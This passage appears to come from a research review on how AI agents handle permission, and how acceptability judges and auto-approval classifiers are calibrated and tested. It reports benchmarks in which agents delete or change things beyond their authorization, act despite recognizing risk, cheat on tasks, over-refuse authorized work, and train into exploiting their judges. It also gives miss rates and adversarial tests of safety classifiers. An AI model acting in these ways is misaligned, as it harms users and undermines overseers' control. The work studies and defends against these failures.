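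A guardrail then compares the predicted harm from releasing an output with the predicted harm from withholding it, and blocks the output if the log-odds of the two predictions differ by too much. This test differs from the rule for asking. A rise in the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% is the same change in log-odds as a rise from 10% to about 53%, but the second rise adds almost 50 times as much expected loss.

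The new theorem addresses the risk that the Predictor itself could cause a disaster by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such Predictors are very rare among all possible ones, and that training won't favor them if it never rewards predictions for their effects on the world. Under those assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against the best inference from the data, so a hazard that the data doesn't reveal could still go undetected.

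The 2026 paper specifies what the step separating claims from facts must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that developers could attach to existing models.

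## Agents that need permission, and agents that act against their own judgment

An agent that is unsure whether to delete a file may lack information or permission. If a user's folder holds two files called final_report.pdf, the agent needs to know which one the user means. Once it knows, it may still need permission to delete that file permanently.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's question mixes a request for permission with a request for information. Language models carried out small office tasks with simulated tools and could stop to ask the user something. The reply was always "Yes, go ahead with that action." Of the 120 questions that asked only for permission, 117 led to the action. The other 107 questions led to it less often. The rate was 65% for questions that offered an alternative, 33% for those about timing, and 75% for those that mixed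 permission and information. "Yes" fully answers "may I delete it?" but not "now or tonight?", so an agent that needs both permission and a fact has to get an answer to each.

### How well models agree with people about when to ask

Each of the 156 scenarios in DelegationBench gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature. In one pair, the user tells the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. In one scenario the agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, and in the other it proposes deleting the thumbnail permanently. The feature that varies is whether the action can be undone, how high the stakes are, whether the user asked for the action,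 or whether other people will see the result, with twelve pairs for each.

Three computer science students labeled every scenario. They agreed moderately on whether to act, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.543 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and less on which of the four responses to choose (0.437). At least two of them chose the same response in 149 scenarios: "act" in 69, "ask for permission" in 71, "ask for a fact" in 8 and "refuse" in 1. Because the last two responses are so rare, the benchmark provides little evidence about how well models recognize missing facts or identify when to refuse.

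Pochampally put each scenario to ten models five times.

| Model | Agreed with the majority label | Acted when the majority would not | Held back when the majority would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 43.8% | 22.0% |
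| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% |

A model that always acted would have scored 46.3%. Each student agreed with the other two in 73.8% to 79.8% of scenarios, so the best model did nearly as well as another student would have. The models differed most in how often they acted when the students would have stopped.

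A policy can score well while ignoring most of what matters. To demonstrate this, Pochampally wrote a keyword rule after seeing the benchmark. The rule was to ask for a fact if the text contained one of 15 phrases about missing information, ask for permission if one of 14 risk words appeared outside the instruction, and otherwise act. It would probably do badly elsewhere, because it was tailored to these scenarios. The rule agreed with the students in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, whereas the models' rates of acting moved in the intended direction in 22 to 34 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model with the highest agreement, didn't change its rate of acting in any of the twelve pairs that varied the stakes.

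Matched pairs show whether a model reacts to a change, but not whether it reacts by the right amount. When the user had asked for something narrower, such as a review of the calendar instead of a new meeting time, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points. The share of student votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in 8 of the 12 cases most students would still have acted. Unlike the models, the students treated an unrequested action as a judgment call rather than as forbidden.

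Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rates of acting by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered them by 0 to 65. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models. These figures are fragile because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. On the remaining pairs, the effect of higher stakes fell from 41.7 points to 12.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

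The format of the question also affects the results. Pochampally put 48 scenarios to the models in five equivalent formats, including one that reordered the options and one that had no fixed options. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of acting varied by 4.2 points across formats, but GPT-OSS-20B's varied by 52.5. A company that tested GPT-OSS-20B's caution in only one format could get a very different result if it chose another. Rotating the order of the options brought every model's answers closer to the students' vote shares, though only slightly for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

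Most of these problems disappeared when a written rule settled the case. Pochampally gave three of the models rules that determined the right decision, and their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions, prompted by mentions of legal holds or reviews that the rule didn't treat as relevant. So the models can follow a rule about permission, but they have difficulty working out what an instruction leaves unsaid. A company can reduce that difficulty by writing down more of its rules, although real policies have gaps and conflicts that these synthetic rules lacked.

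### Asking less when acting

In all of these tests, a model judged an action that someone else had proposed. When Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks, every model asked the user less often than it had chosen to when judging them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of its tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

The experiment doesn't show why models asked less often in the task version. That version hid the proposed action, never mentioned permission and required a different kind of response, and any of these changes could have made asking less likely. Each model still tended to call the proposed tool more often in scenarios where it more often judged that it should act, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.75. But a company can't assume that a deployed agent will ask as often as the model did on a questionnaire.

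This comparison is more reliable than the agreement scores because it doesn't depend on the students' labels. Those labels come from three technically trained students, a small and unusual sample of the people who use agents. The scenarios are also short and invented, and the twelve pairs for each feature come from only three families of situations.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent that doesn't ask for permission may still stay within its instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a test of how often agents overstep, built from 44 documented cases. In a typical example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. For each of 286 tasks, the researchers specified what would complete it and which actions would exceed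 the user's authorization. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that lets a model act as an agent).

Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness. The tasks derive from known failures and put agents under pressure to overstep, so the overall rate is not an estimate for everyday work. The count also leaves out any unauthorized action that the researchers hadn't specified in advance.

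Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorized action, so success didn't show that an agent had stayed within bounds. Overall, the rate of unauthorized actions was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). If the agents had only needed more thought to recognize the boundary, the extra effort should have made a clearer difference.

A test that counted only harmful outcomes would have missed many of the violations. In 91 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. They overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a task (23.5%) than when they encountered malicious text meant to make them overstep (17.6%).

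Agents that asked the user something before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and domain. This doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate, since agents may ask most often when the boundary is easy to see. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized proposal, which a busy person might not do.

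Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested coding agents on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder where one old-looking file holds the only copy of the company's passwords. They count a run as overeager if the agent changes or reads something sensitive that the request didn't cover. Across 500 scenarios, three older models had the following rates of overeager runs:

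| Coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to its practice of asking before it continues. Testing the model alone would therefore be a poor guide to how often the deployed agent oversteps. The rates are probably somewhat too high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the violations the automatic rules had flagged were false alarms, all of one type.

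Stating the boundary also made a difference. In 76 paired scenarios, Qu and colleagues removed a paragraph that listed what the agent was allowed to touch. Inside Claude Code, the overeager rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points in a broader set of scenarios that also varied the files, the wording and the possible violations, so the 17-point figure applies to scenarios that were especially sensitive to the paragraph. Spelling out the permissions in a test prompt can hide the failure that the test is meant to find.

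### Predicting what a user would allow

An AI assistant could ask for permission less often if it could predict people's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a system that predicts approval directly. They asked 205 people whether they would let an AI assistant share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport scan with a travel service. The system combines a language model, which is given the person's earlier decisions, with a recommendation algorithm that finds people who decided similarly. The language model also states its confidence in each prediction, so this is verbalized confidence about permission rather than facts.

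The predictor got 85.1% of decisions right. Always predicting "yes" would have been right about 69% of the time, because people granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test. The predictor wrongly approved 15.2% of the requests that people refused. When Wu and colleagues kept only its high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered just 25.9% of requests.

| Out of 1,000 requests | Decided automatically | Wrong decisions | Left to the user |
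|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 1,000 | about 149 | 0 |
| High-confidence predictions only | 259 | about 15 | 741 |

A user who accepted only the confident predictions would avoid most of the mistakes but still have to answer about three-quarters of the questions. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, the predictor's accuracy was 66.9%, worse than always predicting "yes". With decisions from one to four earlier requests, it rose to 77.7%.

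Wu and colleagues also left out of the test the cases in which people most wanted a say. Participants could answer "always share", "never share", or "yes" or "no" with a request to be asked again next time. On average, they chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so more than half of their answers asked for another chance to decide and were excluded. The predictor's 94.4% accuracy on settled preferences is therefore little evidence of whether it can recognize that a person would want to be asked.

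Even a perfect forecast of approval would reproduce people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed a tool needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to agents. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference, and that a user may have allowed an action without intending it. Refusing one command also doesn't mean rejecting the whole approach. A predictor that learns only from a log of clicks could not make these distinctions.

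### Classifiers that approve actions

Several developers now use a classifier instead of asking the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and frequent prompts lead people to stop paying attention. Auto mode lets low-risk actions, such as reading files, run without review. A separate model checks the rest against the user's messages and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This model doesn't see the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to approve a bad action.

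In Anthropic's test, this classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the underlying miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but had wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Better information about what the command does wouldn't have prevented such an error, because the error was about what the user's words authorized.

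OpenAI built a similar classifier for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it denied 90.3% of synthetic actions in which an agent overstepped, and approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace. They caution that it doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The company behind the coding tool Cursor also has a classifier, which Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They say it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but that figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions it misses. When repeated runs gave different verdicts on the same action, they usually found that the policy or prompt was underspecified, so a company can use varying verdicts to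 find rules that need rewriting.

These miss rates come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the products. They also describe yes-or-no decisions, not calibrated probabilities. To get a probability, a company has to combine the error rates with the share of its own agents' actions that are unacceptable. Suppose Anthropic's rates of 17% and 0.4% apply.

| Share of reviewed actions that are unacceptable | Chance that an approved action is unacceptable |
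|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.17% |
| 10% | 1.9% |

At the earlier costs, it was worth asking about any deletion with more than a 0.5% chance of being unacceptable. By that threshold, the classifier's approval would be enough in the first two rows but not in the third. The company should therefore still have a person review the kinds of action in which agents often overstep, even if the classifier performs equally well on all kinds.

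Later evidence suggests that ordinary human approval is a weak standard for comparison. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and researchers substituted a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt per tester. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code and had less to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Still, a judge calibrated to their decisions would have given these dangerous commands an 86% chance of approval. This is a strong reason to calibrate to careful review, as Shah and colleagues propose, rather than to what people approve as they work.

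The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks designed to find weaknesses in its classifier. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks were ones Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting known examples. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

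### Acting against a correct judgment

The problems discussed so far come from the difficulty of telling whether an action is acceptable. An agent can also correctly judge, with little uncertainty, that an action is unacceptable and take it anyway.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared what models know about risk with what they do. They collected 328 simulated runs in which agents had taken risky actions, and used each run for three tests. In the first, a model read a general description of what the agent did, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered, and said whether it was risky. In the second, it read the full record of the run and made the same judgment. In the third, it took over just before the risky action and chose what to do next.

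Every model recognized the risk in over 98% of the general descriptions. The models recognized it in 60.3% to 88.4% of the full records, but acted safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of the cases they took over. The gap between recognizing risks and acting safely was no smaller for more capable models.

The real contrast is smaller than the reported one. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed the first two tests. The researchers also chose the cases because agents had acted badly in them, and they counted an action as safe only if an automated evaluator gave it the highest score. The models are old now. The gap is too large for these choices to explain easily, but it isn't an estimate of how often agents act against their own judgment in general.

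The attempted remedy is better evidence that models had knowledge they weren't using. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model criticize each proposed action, aided by a step that turned the details of the run into a general description. The agent then revised its plan. The share of safe actions rose from 18.3% to 79.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 9.1% to 72.3% for GPT-4o. Adding only safety instructions to the agent's prompt raised the shares to 55.2% and 53.6%, respectively. Because the critic was the same model as the agent, its advantage came from its separate job and a clearer description, not from greater ability. The safety scores alone don't show how many useful actions the critic also prevented.

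Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. In each of 60 test cases, a tool call would work but a stated policy prohibited it. The models first judged whether to allow or block the call. Separately, the researchers used the probability each model assigned to the text of several tool calls to measure which one it preferred as its next action. In 16 cases, Qwen judged that the call should be blocked but preferred it. Mistral did the same in 35 cases and Gemma in all 60.

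These are preferences among pieces of text, and no one ran the actions. As with sequence likelihood earlier, a familiar-looking command can score well for reasons unrelated to the decision. Gemma's 60 out of 60 may partly reflect how the researchers worded the calls.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models lose track of the policy when they move from judging to acting, and found that the information was still present in their activations. They trained a probe to read "permitted" or "prohibited" from activations during judgment, then applied it without retraining to activations during action selection. It still distinguished the two, with AUROCs of up to 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These are the best results across many layers, so they somewhat overstate the probe's performance.

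The researchers then tested whether that information affects the action. They found a direction in each model's activations that reliably pushed its judgment toward "block". Applying the same push while the model was choosing an action had little effect, shifting the choice only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an equally strong push along a direction derived from the action itself.

A written verdict had much more effect. Putting the word "BLOCK" instead of "ALLOW" in the prompt before the action moved all three models clearly away from the prohibited call. In these models, the judgment seems to affect behavior more as text the model reads than as part of its internal state. This may help explain why Tang and colleagues' critic worked, since the critic gave the agent its objections in writing.

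Models can also admit afterwards that they did something unwanted. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models that had cheated on its tasks said, when asked, that their conduct went against the user's intentions. Those models could evidently tell that their conduct was unwanted, at least when asked about it.

### What an agent believes, reports and does

In the case of the backups on the company's server, "the agent's uncertainty about permission" could refer to any of three numbers: the probability of approval that a probe can read from the agent's activations, the probability the agent states when asked, or the probability a separate judge estimates. The first is the nearest thing to a belief in this setting. All three could differ, and any of them could be well calibrated to the senior engineer's verdicts.

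None of them is the probability that the agent will delete the backups. Two agents could both correctly report a 2% chance that the engineer would approve, yet one could delete the backups in 1% of runs and the other in 60%.

| | Stated chance of approval | Chance of deleting | Chance of an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 2% | 1% | 0.98% |
| Second agent | 2% | 60% | 58.8% |

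The two agents would score the same on any test of their uncertainty about the deletion, so the company needs to measure separately how often each agent does something it has judged unacceptable.

A low stated probability is still useful if something other than the agent acts on it. The company could ask for the agent's estimate before each command and block the command if the estimate is below a threshold. The second agent's estimate would then prevent the deletion, even though it did not affect the agent's own choice. This requires the estimates to stay accurate when they are used to block commands. An agent trained to complete tasks under such a rule would have an incentive to report higher numbers, so the company would have to keep comparing the estimates with the engineer's verdicts.

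Developers can also train agents to report their own violations. Chen and colleagues found that changing the state behind a judgment hardly changed the choice of action, which is a reason to doubt that better reports alone would improve behavior. Rewarding every admission would encourage false confessions, while agents penalized for the violations they admit would be encouraged to stay silent. It is safer to reward a report for matching what an independent check finds, and to keep the task reward the same whatever the agent admits.

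METR found that models admit cheating when they have cheated, but a company would also need to know how often they confess when they have done nothing wrong. Asking an agent whether it went against the user's wishes suggests that it may have, and models can be quick to agree with a suggestion, as Kim and Flanigan's experiments illustrate.

How strongly a confession indicates cheating also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose an agent confesses after 90% of the runs in which it cheated and after 5% of the others. If it cheats in 4% of its runs, the chance that a confession is true is about 43%. If it cheats in half of them, that chance is about 95%, but a run without a confession still has about a 10% chance of involving cheating. When cheating is rare, the company should check a confession before acting on it, and when cheating is common, it should also check the runs without confessions.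 A confession can't restore backups that the agent has already deleted, however common cheating is.

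## How to test an estimate of acceptability

A company that blocks commands based on a score needs to know that the score measures acceptability and not something correlated with it, such as success. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models attempted 201 office tasks. They reached the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, made an unauthorized change in 15.2%, and did both in 11.4%. So about 13% of the successful runs included an unauthorized change, compared with 35% of the failed ones. A score that predicted success perfectly but held no other information about permission would have an AUROC of 0.58 for picking out the authorized runs.

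On AuthorizationBench, the same score would have an AUROC of about 0.50, because agents overstepped in about 19% of runs whether or not they finished the task. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping across their 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. So a score that measures the wrong thing can look slightly valid on one test set and worthless on another.

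### Checking the verdicts first

Before testing a judge, the company has to settle its standard by specifying who reviews, what she sees and when she decides. It then has to test the reviewer. The senior engineer should review some commands twice, a few weeks apart, and a second engineer should review them without seeing her verdicts. If the two engineers disagree on 10% of commands, no judge can agree with them more than 95% of the time on average, because it has to contradict one of them wherever they differ. Experts disagree about permission. In *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), professional penetration testers labeled 4,897 proposed actions and found violations in 7.7% of them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 for their agreement.

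Small errors in the verdicts matter more when unacceptable actions are rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 commands are unacceptable. A hurried reviewer catches 45 of them but also rejects 1% of the acceptable commands. She rejects about 145 commands, 100 of them wrongly, so a perfect judge would appear to miss more than two-thirds of the unacceptable commands. A second review of every rejection would correct most of these mistaken rejections. It wouldn't find the five unacceptable commands she approved, so the company should also recheck a random sample of her approvals.

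Zhang and colleagues used a language model to decide whether agents had overstepped. A person checked 100 runs and agreed with the model on 97. That is accurate enough when 19% of runs overstep, but if only 0.5% did, a 3% error rate could produce six times as many mistakes as real cases.

### When unacceptable actions are rare

Suppose the company has two judges, and 0.5% of its agent's 10,000 commands are unacceptable. The first judge assigns every command a 0.5% chance of being unacceptable. The second assigns a 40% chance to 100 commands and a 0.1% chance to the rest. Its estimates are accurate for both groups, since 40 of the 100 commands are unacceptable and 10 of the other 9,900 are.

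| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0050 | 0.0034 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Unacceptable commands found by reviewing the 100 with the highest scores | 0.5 on average | 40 |

Both judges are calibrated, but only the second helps the engineer. Their Brier scores are so close to zero that the difference is easy to overlook.

A high AUROC can also mislead. A classifier that flags 95% of unacceptable commands and 5% of acceptable ones has an AUROC of 0.95, but at this base rate only about 9% of the commands it flags are unacceptable. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), a paper on finding security flaws in software, deals with the same problem by using a model's scores only to decide what to examine first. Confirming a flaw takes further analysis and an attempt to reproduce it. The most useful figure for the company is the share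 of unacceptable commands the engineer would find in the number of reviews she has time for.

Rarity also limits what a review can show when it finds no unacceptable commands. If each command independently has a probability *p* of being unacceptable, the chance of finding none in *n* commands is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 600 commands, this is 5% when *p* is about 0.5%. So if the engineer reviews 600 random commands and finds nothing wrong, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.5%. The bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.05% would take a review of 6,000 commands that also found nothing wrong.

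Calibration matters most near the probabilities at which the company makes decisions. If the agent should ask whenever the chance of an unacceptable deletion exceeds c/L, or 0.5% with the earlier values, the company needs to know whether estimates of 0.3% are accurate. Calibration error is usually computed with ten equal-width bins, which puts all estimates below 10% in the same bin. The judge described earlier, which estimates 0.3% when the true rate is 3%, has a calibration error of only 0.027, which looks excellent. The company should use narrower bins near the threshold, such as below 0.1%, 0.1% to 0.5%, 0.5% to 2%, and above 2%.

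An error that large is fairly easy to detect. If the true rate is 3%, a random sample of 100 commands from that bin has a 95% chance of including at least one unacceptable command. Confirming that a rate of 0.3% is below 0.5% is much harder. Even if the judge's estimate is exactly right, a sample of 600 has only about a one-in-six chance of containing no unacceptable commands.

In long tasks, the company should also check calibration at different stages. Lin and colleagues found that pooling estimates from all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

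The test should also weight errors by frequency and severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends weighting the failure rate for each category of harm by how common that category is in real use, since a 1% failure rate matters more in a common category than in a rare one. Severity matters because a judge that misses ten unacceptable deletions, at a loss of 200 each, does 100 times as much damage as one that misses ten badly timed restarts, at a loss of 2 each.

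Hu combines rarity and severity in one formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

π is the share of items that are harmful, and λ is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. The table applies Hu's error rates to a stream of commands, of which 0.5% are unacceptable.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B (10% false alarms, 54% misses) | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (19% false alarms, 9% misses) | 0.19 | 0.27 |
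| Never flagging anything | 0.005 | 1.00 |

If misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo does better than Qwen even though it misses more than half of the harmful items, and using no moderator does better than either. Qwen is clearly best when a miss counts 200 times as much as a false alarm. Hu measured these error rates on a set in which half the items were harmful, and the rates might differ on real commands.

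The company can also weight the Brier score by severity, but the weight must depend on the type of action, not on the verdict. If it gave a weight of 200 only to commands that turned out to be unacceptable, the score would no longer be proper. A judge that estimated a 0.5% chance that a command was unacceptable would get its best expected score by reporting 50%.

### Separating permission from difficulty

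To find out whether a score measures permission or success, the company can vary one while holding the other fixed. For example, it could write four versions of a deletion task. In two, the owner has approved the deletion, and in the other two, a legal order forbids it. In one version of each pair, the command is simple. In the other, a second program may be holding the files open, so the command could fail.

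| Version | Score for success | Score for permission | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, easy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Permitted, hard | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Forbidden, easy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Forbidden, hard | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Average effect of permission | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Average effect of difficulty | 0.45 | 0 | 0.20 |

If a test set contained only the first and last versions, all three scores would separate the permitted deletion from the forbidden one perfectly. Including the middle two versions makes it possible to tell the scores apart.

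A good score for acceptability may still change somewhat with difficulty. The engineer might refuse a deletion because it could fail halfway and leave a database damaged. She should therefore review all four versions, and the company should check that the score changes about as much as her verdicts do.

The same design can rule out other explanations, such as a reaction to alarming words. In six sets of four scenarios, Pochampally varied risky-sounding wording and real risk separately, for example by having the agent "permanently delete" or "remove" either a disposable cache file or thesis_final.docx. Pochampally also describes AgentBoundary, a 2026 test that varied how risky an action looked and whether it was permitted. Models were good at blocking unauthorized actions but often refused authorized ones that looked risky, which suggests that their decisions depended partly on how risky an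 action looked.

The length of a run can also distort test results. Matsnev scored whole runs by multiplying an agent's confidence at each step, which gives longer runs lower scores. When Matsnev replaced the confidences with random numbers, the products still helped to detect failed runs, though only slightly on one benchmark. If agents overstep more often on long runs, a meaningless score for acceptability could pass a test in the same way. The company should also run its own test with random scores for comparison.

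Several recent studies use parts of this design. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. An agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline or ask about the other, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing they shouldn't have, then told the user they couldn't complete the task. In some pairs, the reason to hold back was a missing detail or a broken tool, so a high score wouldn't show that a model understood permission in particular.

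*SteerBench-Work* (2026) gives the model all the information it needs for a workplace task, leaving only authorization, evidence, consequences and irreversibility in question. According to Pochampally, models in that test held back authorized work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

Other studies leave permission unchanged and vary other factors. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) crosses three: how urgent the task is, whether the agent has lost information about its limits, and whether an unsafe option is available. Urgency shouldn't change an acceptability score, but lost information might. A judge that can't see a rule has reason to be less sure, even though the action is just as forbidden.

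*The Troy Moment* (2026) studied agents that were repairing software and could see what other agents had done. In a small follow-up, the agents took more steps on longer tasks but were no more willing to treat another agent's behavior as permission. Difficulty should not make an agent more willing to judge something permitted, so this is the right pattern, but the follow-up had only five tasks and 40 usable runs.

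These studies all measure what agents decide or do, but none varies permission and difficulty independently and then measures how much a stated probability changes. In DelegationBench, some of the matched pairs meant to vary stakes or reversibility also changed whether the task could succeed, a confusion this design should prevent.

### Unfamiliar cases and trained policies

The company should test its judge on unfamiliar cases by withholding whole categories from training, such as every command that involves customer data or every command from one team, and then measuring calibration and ranking on each category. The average across categories isn't enough, because a judge could do well on the common ones and fail on the one where mistakes do the most harm.

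A policy trained against the judge is a harder test, because training favors plans that the judge wrongly scores highly. Suppose 0.5% of the plans an agent might write are unacceptable, but the judge mistakenly gives them its highest scores. An agent that submits its first plan submits an unacceptable one 0.5% of the time. If it writes 10 plans and submits the one that the same judge scores highest, the rate is 4.9%. With 100 plans, it is 39%.

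To test for this, the company can keep the judge fixed and train a copy of the agent to get high scores from it. At several points in training, the engineer should review a random sample of the copy's actions, using the raw logs rather than the copy's explanations. If the judge's average score rises while her approval rate stays flat or falls, the copy is exploiting the judge. Zhou, Wen and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues found this pattern in judgments of correctness and preference, but didn't test judgments of permission.

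### Choosing cases for expensive review

The engineer's time is limited, so the company wants the verdicts that will improve its judge the most. Suppose it has four judges, trained on different parts of the data, and considers each equally likely to be right. Let *y* be the engineer's verdict, *J* the judge that is right, and pⱼ judge *j*'s probability that she will approve. By the earlier formula for reducible uncertainty, the mutual information between the verdict and the right judge is

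I(y; J) = H(p̄) − (1/4) Σ H(pⱼ)

where p̄ is the average of the four probabilities.

If all four judges say 0.5, the average is 0.5 and H(p̄) is 1 bit. Each judge's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose they say 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95. The average is still 0.5, but each judge is fairly sure:

H(0.05) = H(0.95) = −0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 = 0.29 bits

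The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

In the second case, a verdict changes how much to trust each judge. If the engineer approves, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the two judges that gave 0.95 from 50% to 95%. The next time the four judges split the same way, the weighted forecast will be about 0.9 instead of 0.5. In the first case the weights don't change, because every judge predicted the verdict equally well.

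Selecting cases by answer uncertainty would give the engineer different commands to review. The last three columns are in bits.

| Command | Chance of success | Judges' chances of approval | Answer uncertainty | Total acceptability uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old logs that a program may be using | 0.50 | 0.99 from all four | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Search an employee's mailbox for an error report | 0.95 | 0.50 from all four | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0 |
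| Delete backups that a legal order may cover | 0.99 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

If she can review only one and chooses by answer uncertainty, she would review the logs, which she would almost certainly approve. Choosing by total uncertainty about acceptability leaves the mailbox and the backups tied, while choosing by mutual information leads her to the backups.

The agent should still ask before searching the mailbox, because a 50% chance of refusal is high. The company can use mutual information to find the verdicts that would help it learn most about its judges, but not to decide which actions are too risky to run. Ranking actions by mutual information differs most from ranking them by risk when harms are rare. If three judges give a deletion a 0.1% chance of being unacceptable and the fourth gives it 10%, the average is about 2.6%, well above the 0.5% threshold for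 asking. But the mutual information is only 0.05 bits, so the deletion would be far down a list ranked by mutual information.

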